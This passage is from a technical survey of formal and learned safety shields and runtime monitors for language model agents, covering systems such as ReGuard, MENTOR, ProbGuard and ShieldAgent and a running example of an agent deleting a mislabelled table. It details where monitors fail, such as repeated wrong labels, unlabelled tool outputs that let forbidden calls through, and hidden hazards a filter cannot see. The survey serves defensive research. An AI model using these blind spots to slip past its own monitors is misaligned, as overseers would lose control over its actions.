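The program also calculates the lowest risk. If the gap between the two is too wide, it collects more runs like the ones that could have produced that trace. This directs the sampling towards rare situations that ordinary sampling would mostly miss.

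In a small version of the Evade model, a monitor that used single estimates instead of ranges underestimated the risk on almost half the traces. The monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error. On a larger version, it took about 20 milliseconds to assess a trace, compared with 1.8 for the single-estimate monitor. But on an airport model with 10,760 states, the estimates were far from the correct ones, and training on a model twice that size didn't finish within 12 hours.

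Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities if the learner has the right set of states. When they left out some of the variables, the monitor remained cautious in most tests, but in a model of snakes and ladders it significantly underestimated some risks.

This method has the best chance of catching the repeated wrong label. Its states combine the hidden facts with the latest observation, so "live table, last label was test" is a separate state. If the training runs include several looks at the same table, the program can learn that one "test" label is almost always followed by another. The second label then hardly changes the probability of L, which stays near 4.5%.

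But the model's states record only the latest observation. If the agent calls "backup" between two looks, the latest observation is "ok", and the next label would again count as new evidence. To handle this, the states would also have to record whether the configuration file is right. Otherwise, more data would only narrow the ranges around an error rate of 10% and make the monitor more confident in the wrong answer.

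### Planning for the worst transition probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine ranges for the transition probabilities with a limit on total risk. Their shield gives the agent a violation budget y, which starts at the largest total risk allowed. When the agent chooses an action a in state s, it must also assign a budget v(s′) to every state s′ that could come next. The shield allows the choice only if

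max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

where P can be any transition probabilities within the ranges. Each v(s′) must also be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from s′. Once the next state is known, its assigned budget becomes the new y. (The agent may also choose at random, in which case the condition applies to the average.)

In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. Before the toss, it can assign 100% to table A and 0% to table B. It may then delete the table if A comes up, but not if B does. Because the agent commits to this assignment in advance, the shield no longer has to infer what the agent would have done on the other branch.

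This explains how Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove a result that seems to conflict with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues. They show that every strategy the shield allows stays within the limit, and that every safe strategy has an allowed counterpart with nearly the same expected reward. The second claim requires further conditions, including one on how the shield simplifies the state. A language model agent, or a program acting on its behalf, would need some way to assign these budgets.

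The ranges come from sampling each action in each state, again with the Clopper–Pearson method. No amount of sampling can prove that a transition is impossible, and a missing transition is as dangerous here as it is for a support-based shield. The method therefore requires either a known set of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for every possible transition.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. When the program could build a shield, the agent met the required safety level. Agents with a shield that used single estimates often earned high rewards, but they often broke the limit when the samples were small or moderate. With more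 data, agents using the robust shield earned rewards close to those of agents whose shield used the true model. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

The method would not help with the repeated wrong label, because the shield reads the safety-relevant part of the state directly. It has ranges for how often a backup fails, but it does not model the chance that a label is wrong. If a designer used the label as the state, the shield would treat the table as a test copy after a single "test" label and allow the deletion.

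### Including the doubt in the model

A belief can handle repeated labels if the hidden state includes whether their errors are independent. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that wrong labels come from a configuration file and always repeat, and a 95% chance that the errors are independent. The monitor then tracks which case holds along with the state of the table, using the same update as before. The table below shows the probability of L after different numbers of "test" labels in a row.

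| "test" labels in a row | Independent errors | Repeating errors | 5% chance that errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.53% | 4.5% | 0.76% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 4.5% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 4.5% | 0.33% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 4.5% | 0.57% |
| 50 | under 0.0001% | 4.5% | 4.1% |

In the last column, the probability of L never falls below about 0.33% and starts to rise after four labels. If errors were independent, a real test copy would return "test" ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A long run of identical labels is therefore evidence that the errors repeat, in which case the extra labels give no information about the table.

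The 5% is a guess. Repeatedly looking at tables whose true state is known would give a better estimate. The shield would still allow the deletion after two labels with a 1% threshold, but no number of labels would be enough at 0.1%, so the agent would have to make a backup. A backup after the third label lowers the probability of L to about 0.03%, because backup failure is independent of the configuration file.

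## Can the safe region be learned instead of computed?

To compute a winning region, someone has to write down a model with a finite list of states, and for a web shop or a company's computer systems that list would be far too long. Control engineers have a similar problem with robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, and some now train neural networks to learn the safe region from simulated or recorded runs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language model agents. The learned shield did well in tests where the agent could read everything relevant to safety. Experiments with robots suggest that such shields do much worse when the hazard is hidden.

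### Distance to failure

The control-theory approach starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and elsewhere measures how far away failure is. For a shopping agent, it could be the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from there, if it follows the policy that keeps this smallest margin as large as possible:

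V(s) = max over policies of min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)

The safe region is the set of states where V(s) ≥ 0. V(s) depends only on the worst moment, not on the sum of rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

If each action a leads from s to a known next state s′, the value satisfies this Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Suppose an agent has $50 to spend and can sign up for a service that costs $40 now and another $30 at a renewal it can't cancel.

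| State | Margin | What can happen next | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $50 left | 50 | wait (stay in A) or sign up (go to B) | 50 |
| B: $10 left, renewal due | 10 | the service renews (go to C) | −20 |
| C: $20 overdrawn | −20 | stay in C | −20 |

To find the values, a program starts with the margins and applies the equation until the values stop changing. The value of B drops to min{10, −20} = −20, while the value of A stays at 50 because the agent can wait. B is therefore outside the safe region, although the account still has money in it.

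A shield needs a value for each action, written Q(s, a). Signing up in A has a value of −20, so the shield blocks it and can substitute waiting, the action with the highest value. The shield can therefore use Q both to block actions and to choose replacements.

A neural network can't go through every state, so it learns from sampled steps. The equation above is then unreliable because it can have several solutions. For example, V(A) = 20 also satisfies it, since waiting leads back to A. Pandya and colleagues use a discounted version from earlier work, which has only one solution:

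Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

At γ = 0.99, the setting they used, signing up has a value of −19.7. The discount makes later failures count for less, so with γ below 1/3 the value would be positive and the shield would allow the agent to sign up.

### Barrier functions over beliefs

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that is zero or more throughout a safe set. The shield requires

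dh/dt ≥ −h

so the machine may approach the edge of the set quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. Among the controls that satisfy this condition, the shield picks the one nearest to what the agent asked for. The designer usually chooses h by hand and has to make sure that a suitable control always exists.

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define h on beliefs instead of states. Their belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which a standard program called an extended Kalman filter updates from sensor readings. In their simplest example, a drone flies along a line towards a wall at position 2, and the probability that it is past the wall must stay below 10%. This gives

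h(b) = 2 − μ − 1.28σ

(The paper prints a plus sign before the last term in this example, but its general formula has a minus.) If σ is 0.5, the estimated position may go up to 1.36. If σ grows to 1, the limit drops to 0.72, so the drone has to back away from the wall as its position becomes less certain. A test with a real drone, which had only a speed sensor and flew in the wind from a fan, showed the same effect. As uncertainty grew, the shield kept the drone closer to the middle of the permitted area, even though a person was trying to steer it out.

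Between sensor readings, the belief changes predictably and the shield can keep h from going negative. But a new reading can move the belief out of the safe set at once. In a version of the drone example with a 1% risk limit, the probability of this is up to 9% per reading. To guard against it, the shield can keep the belief a little further inside the set. In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, Vahs and colleagues recorded one collision without this extra distance and none with it. Two earlier methods had three collisions each.

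These guarantees apply to each moment separately. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends them to a whole run, but small risks add up here too. If the risk between readings is at most δ, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through M readings is (1 − δ)^M. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot can find its position only by bumping into walls. The researchers had to set δ at 10%, or the robot would not move at all. A run could last for 50 readings, so the guaranteed probability of safety was only about 0.5%, though 87–97% of runs stayed safe in practice. The proof also assumes that the belief is accurate, that the shield always finds a permitted control, and that a reading never moves the belief out of the safe set.

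The same paper gives clear evidence that a shield must be paired with an agent that seeks information. In another task, a robot must reach a goal using only noisy measurements of its distance to an antenna. With the shield alone, the robot stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal safely in only 5%. With a learned controller that moves it to where it can reduce its uncertainty, the robot reached the goal safely in 40% of runs without the shield and 95% with it.

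A belief can also cover an unknown number of hazards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, limit the expected number of moving objects in the danger zone around a robot. For a 5% risk, the limit is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051 objects. Their shield took under 5 milliseconds per decision on average, and they tested it on an underwater robot. A similar count might suit an agent that doesn't know how many other programs are writing to its database.

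For the table example, a designer could set h(b) = λ − b(L), where λ is the risk threshold. But the rule about slowing down wouldn't help, because an agent can't delete a table gradually. A safety value function doesn't depend on gradual movement, so it suits tool calls better.

### A learned shield for language model agents

Pandya and colleagues describe the agent's situation as a POMDP with hidden world states and text observations. They distinguish the text the model writes from the physical action that follows. "Steer left" may become a steering command, or a human driver may read it as advice and decide what to do. Instead of a reward, they use a margin function that measures outcomes, such as the user's bank balance, rather than the wording of the text.

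The agent can't see the state, so they define the safe region over its history. The language model turns its recent observations and actions into an internal encoding z. A decoder D turns z back into a world state, and F is the set of failure states. The safe region is then

Ω* = { z₀ : some policy keeps D(zₜ) outside F at every time t ≥ 0 }

Their shield, ReGuard, is itself a language model, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Training repeats these steps in a simulator:

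1. The model reads a text description of the situation.
2. It gives a score to each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. The training program treats these scores as safety values.
3. It usually writes the token with the highest score but sometimes tries another one. Only tokens that the original model finds likely are allowed, which helps to prevent gibberish.
4. When the action is complete, the simulator carries it out and returns the margin of the new state.
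5. The program adjusts the model so that its scores fit the discounted equation better.

Training took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task. Once trained, the shield allows a proposed action if the action's safety value is positive. Otherwise, a fallback policy writes a safer action instead of the usual refusal. The shield doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so the same one works with different agents.

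#### Driving

In the first task, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the agent repeatedly chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues call this "a standard toy problem" in the version they presented at IASEAI 2026, a conference on safe and ethical AI. For comparison, they could compute a nearly ideal shield for this task from the true state. They first let each fallback policy drive the whole way.

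| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Copies the policy above, reads only text | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
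| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The large models had no training on the task, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Comparing ReGuard with the policy trained on a language model's judgements is more useful, because both learned the same task. Learning from outcomes in the simulator worked much better than learning from another model's judgement of each action.

ReGuard was less good at recognising danger. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy then failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates how well the fallback can recover. Letting the other 44% through is a serious weakness in a shield.

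ReGuard was then tested as a shield around Llama models of different sizes. The comparison was a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which isn't an option in a moving car. The agents it guarded reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a fallback policy to LlamaGuard barely helped because it detected danger only when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard predicts further ahead, and the agents it guarded had the highest success rates.

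A database deletion can usually wait, so refusing it may be enough. A fallback matters more when waiting causes damage, such as when a disk is filling up or an unwanted subscription is about to renew.

#### Shopping and advice

In the shopping task, the agent has to bring a cart's total below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. This requires planning, since the agent can run out of removals with expensive items still in the cart. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The Llama models without safety training succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

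In the last task, the agent advises a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver does the opposite of the advice unless the agent says it is urgent. This contrary driver reached the goal safely in 26.4% of runs on its own and in 41.6% when ReGuard gave advice at dangerous moments. With an ordinary driver, the rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. But the prompt told ReGuard the correct steering choice, so this task mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

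### When one history fits two states

The decoder D returns a single state for each history. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a history may fit several states. The shield would then have to require that none of those states is a failure, but they leave this case to earlier work on worst-case safety values.

In the table example, a history with one "test" label fits both T and L. The shield would block the deletion if the decoder returned {T, L}. A decoder that returns only T makes the same mistake as a monitor that tracks only the most likely state.

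The simulator has access to the true state and returns its margin, so the trained network doesn't use this decoder. But the network still receives the same history in T and L, so it can give only one score for both and will learn roughly the average of their margins. Suppose the task ends with the deletion, and the margin is +1 if no data is lost and −1 if data is lost. After one "test" label, the average is 21/22 − 1/22, or about 0.91. This is positive, so the shield allows a deletion with a 4.5% risk of losing data. It would block the deletion only if the designer had set the margin for lost data below −21. Only the margin's sign determines what is safe when the state is visible, but its size also matters when the state is hidden, so a designer who chooses the size may be setting a risk threshold without realising it.

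The three tasks couldn't reveal this problem because their prompts contain everything relevant to safety. The driving prompt gives the car's position and heading and the distance to each obstacle. The shopping prompt gives the prices, the total and the number of removals left. The adviser's prompt even includes the contrary driver's habit.

### Robots that can't see the hazard

Robotics researchers have tested shields called latent safety filters on hidden hazards. These filters use a neural network's compressed encoding of camera images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced them in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). In a small simulated task where the images showed the relevant information, their filter kept a robot safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter that used the true state.

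Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety filter on two tasks in which an ordinary camera doesn't show the danger. In the first, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it also had a thermal camera, but failed to lift it in 17 when it had only the ordinary camera.

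In the second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only once it happens. With the camera alone, the system predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each problem. For the wax, they trained the network to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, then removed the thermal camera. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often too early. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but still couldn't detect when the wax was too hot. Similarly, a tool-using agent might learn that backups make deletion safer but be unable to detect whether a particular table has one.

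For the rice, they used conformal prediction to choose a stricter alarm threshold, aiming to miss about 12% of spills. Both versions then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials. But the camera-only version stopped the robot from tilting an empty bottle in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for the version with the touch sensor. Calibration kept the risk near its target but caused many more false blocks.

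### What can still be guaranteed

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for ReGuard, but they note that conformal prediction could add one after training. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove such a result for any learned filter that gives each action a danger score. The calibration examples here are n harmful actions, and their scores determine the alarm threshold. The filter then accepts a new harmful action with probability at most δ, provided that

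n ≥ 1/δ − 1

A limit of 2% needs at least 49 harmful examples, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained filter, though such a filter will refuse more safe actions. As with the conformal shield described earlier, the guarantee requires new actions to be exchangeable with the examples.

Mootz and colleagues also prove that calibration can't separate two states with the same encoding. Any filter that reads only the encoding and the action must treat both states alike, so if an action is safe in one and harmful in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them.

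The experiment tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, where a block appeared in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the network's encoding could still leave it out. The experiment compared three designs, each set to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

| How the encoding learned about safety | Harmful actions accepted | Harmful actions accepted, block only | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
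|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Safety labels added to the main network's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three designs came close to the 2% target overall, but the first accepted 15.3% of the harmful actions in which the block caused the danger. Its overall rate stayed near the target because it missed very few collisions with the walls. A shield for a tool-using agent could similarly catch 98% of all harmful calls and still miss many deletions of wrongly labelled tables, if such deletions were a small part of the test data.

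*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) finds that a safety proof about an encoding can still hold for the real system if the differences the encoding leaves out shrink over time. If those differences grow and no observation reveals them, there may be no such proof. A missing backup doesn't reappear by itself, so a proof for a shield can't assume that the difference between having a backup and not having one will shrink.

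The separate network in the maze worked because the block appeared in the images. A language model shield could likewise learn to detect a backup warning thousands of lines back in the agent's log. But no network can learn to detect something the log doesn't contain, such as whether a backup that returned "ok" really worked.

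## Which formal monitors guard language model agents today?

Formal monitors for language model agents can enforce a company's travel rules, predict accidents several steps ahead and limit the probability of a data leak. But most treat each tool output as conclusive. Of six such systems from 2025 and 2026, only one tracks uncertainty about the environment from one tool call to the next.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed the field in May 2026 and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors covered only single steps or short horizons. MENTOR, a shield that appeared that October, looks ahead over a whole task.

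### A travel manual turned into a game

Of the six systems, MENTOR is the closest to a shield computed from a winning region. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build it from a manual written for people. Their example is a manual for booking business trips, with three rules:

- Check the distance before booking anything.
- Don't book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- Don't book business class unless there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

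Language models first translate the manual into linear temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about the order of events. For a trip from x to y, the two rules about distance become:

¬booked(x, y) W checked_distance(x, y)

G( distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y) )

W means "weak until", so the agent may not book anything until it has checked the distance. G means "always", so once a check has shown a distance below 500 km, flights on that route stay forbidden. A third formula, F booked_ok(x, y), requires the agent to eventually get a confirmed booking. Without it, an agent could check the distance, stop there and still comply.

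A program then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent's moves are tool calls, and the environment's moves are their results. Each position in the game records the requirements that the rest of the run must meet, and the shield uses this record as its state.

At each of the agent's positions, the program marks some calls as *unsafe* because they break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It marks others as *progressing* because they help meet an outstanding requirement. Together, these marks are called a strategy template. The agent may make any call that isn't unsafe, including one that makes no progress.

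In the example, the user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

1. The agent tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call and suggests checking the distance first.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and the shield blocks that too.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so flights are allowed.
4. The agent tries to book business class. The shield blocks the call and suggests economy.
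5. The agent books an economy seat and gets a confirmation. Only now may it end the task.

The template covers only the choice of tool. For arguments such as the travel class, the shield uses a constraint solver, which checks the proposed values and can search for permitted ones.

The shield usually sends its verdict and advice as text along with the tool's output. If it can access the model's next-token probabilities, it can also block tokens that lead only to unsafe calls, by setting their probability to zero, and raise the probability of tokens that lead to calls that make progress.

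These checks protect the agent only against breaches of the formulas, which may not match the manual. To reduce errors, one language model writes the formulas and another writes test runs that it labels as compliant or not. A program reports where the formulas and labels disagree, and a third model settles any disagreements that remain. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that final agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. Translation is a weak point in general. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25–34% of the time.

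The choice of translator strongly affects compliance. In tests on a manual for company IT operations, a small Qwen3 agent complied in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas, and on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model wrote them.

### One label or none

The shield needs the result of each tool call to follow the game. Many tools return ordinary text, so another language model, the labeller, reads it and assigns a label. The specification lists a few possible labels for each tool, such as "under 500 km" and "500 km or more". The labeller must return one of them or none, and the shield treats its answer as correct.

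With the formulas above, an unclear output could let a forbidden call through. Suppose the distance tool returns a garbled message and the labeller doesn't label it. The agent has still checked the distance, so the first formula no longer forbids bookings. But distance_small is false, so the ban on flights doesn't apply either. The shield would allow a flight even if the trip were only 300 km long. A safer formula would forbid flights until an output has received the label "500 km or more".

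In the table-deletion example, the result also depends on how the manual is written. If the manual allows deletion only after "verify" has returned "good", the shield blocks the same deletions as the support-based shield. If the manual only requires a backup, the output "ok" meets the requirement, although the table may still be live with no backup. The game contains only calls and labelled outputs, so whoever writes the manual has to reason about the hidden state.

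A poor labeller can make an agent perform worse with the shield than without it. Anand and colleagues tested different labellers with the Qwen3 agent in a domain called Sneaky Sasquatch. The agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, on 68% with a small open model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels, and on between 2% and 7% with five open-weight models that had no special training. Without a shield, it succeeded on 33% of tasks under a stricter test, which required success in all five runs. In a retail domain, however, the choice of labeller made little difference.

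### What MENTOR achieved

The experiments used three benchmarks with eight domains. Each benchmark provides manuals, tools, tasks and a program that scores compliance. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five runs when the shield gave its advice as text.

| Benchmark and domain | Agent | No shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA, operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
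| MANTRA, Sneaky Sasquatch | GPT-5.4 mini | 49% | 63% |
| MANTRA, retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| MANTRA, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 76% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3.6 (27B) | 82% | 90% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 85% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | Qwen3.6 (27B) | 87% | 92% |

On AgentOrca, the weakest agent, Llama 3.1, gained the most. But Anand and colleagues found that written advice generally works best for stronger agents, which can act on it. On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes kept making blocked calls despite the advice. The version of the shield that changes token probabilities raised Llama 3.1's success rate on MANTRA from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

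With written advice, the small open model Gemma 4 reached 72% on the operations tasks, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4 mini and 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without a shield. Each domain has only 39 to 57 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The remaining two domains come from SOP-Bench, which Anand and colleagues left out of their main results because its scorer doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake domain, the benchmark counted some runs by unshielded Qwen3 as successes, but 68% of those runs had registered a patient with details that contradicted earlier lookups. With the shield's text feedback, none of the runs counted as successes had done this.

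Even with a correct translation and correct labels, the shield didn't fully enforce the requirement to finish the task. On MANTRA, after 25 tool calls, it let the agent stop on request, whether or not the task was complete.

### Learning how often runs go wrong

MENTOR's game covers every result the environment might produce but does not model how likely each one is. ProbGuard, a monitor first called Pro2Guard (Wang and Sun, 2025), instead predicts risk from past runs.

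The designer picks a few yes-or-no predicates, whose values at a given moment form the state. In the original example, a household robot might heat a fork in a microwave. The predicates are whether the fork is inside the microwave and whether it is on, and the state is unsafe when both are true. A program reads the predicates at each step of the recorded runs and counts how often one state follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no separate actions.

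To avoid treating rare events as impossible, the program adds one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of moves out of s, and k is the number of states that can follow s. If the agent left a state eight times and always went to the same one of two possible next states, the other still gets a probability of 10%.

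The risk r(s) of eventually reaching the unsafe state is 1 in that state, 0 once the task has ended safely, and otherwise

r(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r(s′)

The risk of heating the fork is 0.04 at the start and rises to 0.34 once the fork is inside the microwave. A monitor with a limit of 0.05 would therefore intervene before the agent turned the microwave on. The latest version replaces this example with one in which an agent might leave the kitchen with the stove on.

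These risks depend on the agent's habits as well as on the environment. A robot that usually takes the fork out has a lower risk than one that usually presses "start". If a company switches to another language model, the old chain may no longer apply. The chain also doesn't show which action would be safest, whereas a learned safety value for each action does.

The latest version of the paper gives the results below for an agent based on GPT-4o mini in simulated household tasks. The monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below the threshold in the second column.

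| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Ask the agent to reflect | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The first version reported that stopping the agent enforced safety on 93.6% of unsafe tasks and left 17.54% of tasks completed, while asking it to reflect enforced safety on 65.37% and left 80.4% completed. The new table shows that all four figures are relative to the agent without a monitor. Stopping cut the unsafe rate from 40.6% to 2.6%, a 93.6% reduction, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. With reflection, the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor, and 14.1% of tasks were still unsafe.

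In reflection mode, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt but never overrides the agent's choice. It is not a shield, because it depends on the agent to heed the warning.

Wang and Sun also prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated risk is probably close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. Wang and Sun used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything in the history that affects future risk.

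The same method gave warnings before all seven traffic violations and collisions in tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the setting that produced it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only setting without false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

In the example of choosing which table to delete, the predicates would have to come from tool outputs. The chain would then assign the same average risk to a test copy and a live table wrongly labelled as one, as a learned safety value would. Repeating "look" would change that risk only if a predicate counted the labels.

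### Rules over yes-or-no facts

*AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier system from the same group as ProbGuard, needs no model of what will happen next. Each of its rules has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment, a rule can require the user's confirmation if the amount exceeds a limit. The developers built versions for agents that run code, control household robots or drive cars.

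The rules check facts about the agent's calls and, in the tests of Anand and colleagues, the results of earlier calls. A hand-written labeller found those facts in text by searching for fixed words and patterns. Such a system guarantees that it applies the rules as written. The rules of *AgentSpec* worked well with a capable agent, Qwen3.6, which complied fully in all five runs on 77% of 43 operations tasks, compared with 70% under MENTOR and 60% without a shield. With the smaller Qwen3, the figure was at most 26%, compared with 58% under MENTOR. One difference is that MENTOR suggests a permitted call each time it blocks one.

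*AgentSpec* needs no calculation to handle a hidden fact, such as whether the user intended a payment, because it can ask the user. But someone has to foresee the doubtful case and write a rule for it.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, let a language model extract the rules from policy documents and then attach a weight to each one. Before judging an action, their system breaks the relevant rules into yes-or-no facts. It searches the agent's history, calls content-moderation tools and uses small trained models to answer yes or no. It doesn't stop until every fact has a value. Then it compares two imagined worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. The probability of a world is

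P(world) = (1/Z) · exp( sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The shield allows the action only if

P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

Suppose the only rule is "delete a table only if it has a backup", with a weight of 2, and ε is zero. If the system has decided that there is no backup, deleting breaks the rule. The world with the deletion has a probability of about 12% and the world without it about 88%, so the shield blocks the deletion. If the system has decided that there is a backup, the rule holds in both worlds, each has a probability of 50%, and the deletion passes.

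The probabilities reflect how important the rules are, because training sets the weights to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and they don't measure doubt about the backup. A system that was 51% sure of the backup and one that was 99% sure would both enter "yes" and allow the deletion. Formal checking of the rules therefore can't correct a wrong answer about the facts.

Chen and colleagues tested the shield on web agents in six environments, including a shop and GitLab. They produced 3,110 unsafe runs for the test by attacking an agent. The shield classified 90–92% of runs correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe ones and identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. When it gave live feedback, agents complied with policy more often on the tasks they completed. On GitLab, the share of completed tasks that followed policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

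### Carrying the doubt forward

A monitor that makes a yes-or-no judgment about each source can miss a risk that builds up across several. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes two messages that may contain a company's confidential information, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that rounds each probability to 0 or 1 treats both messages as harmless. But if the two probabilities describe independent events, there is about a 59% chance that at least one message is confidential.

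Their monitor keeps the probabilities. Its state is a list of facts, such as which files contain sensitive data, and each starting fact has a range of probabilities. The ranges come from classifiers and from measured failure rates of tools. Written rules describe how each command passes sensitivity on. For example, a copied file is sensitive if the original was, and a merged file is sensitive if either source was.

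In the main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A to remove sensitive data, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if B was, or if A was and the redaction failed.

If the three facts are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%, but nobody has shown that they are. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, which gives a 10% chance that sensitive data from A survives. If the tool also never fails when B is sensitive, the total is 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, while a monitor that assumed independence would allow it.

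Solving the problem exactly means finding the worst probability distribution μ over all combinations of facts:

R* = max over μ of Σ μ(x), summed over all unsafe combinations x

The distribution must match the given ranges and the rules for each command. Forty facts have about a trillion combinations, so the monitor keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers, and solves an easier problem. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the result is never lower than the true worst case. The guarantee holds only if the starting ranges and the rules for each command are right and an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail.

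This monitor addresses the problem of one mistake producing three labels. If a redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing on a file, running it twice lowers that chance to 1% only if the two failures are independent. The monitor keeps the estimate at 10% because the tool may miss the same data both times.

The approach could also help with the table deletion. Suppose the agent has made one backup and hasn't called "look", and the 10% failure rate is an average over all kinds of table. The risk is 3% if failures are independent of whether a table is live, but 10% if they all happen on live tables, and the monitor would use the higher figure.

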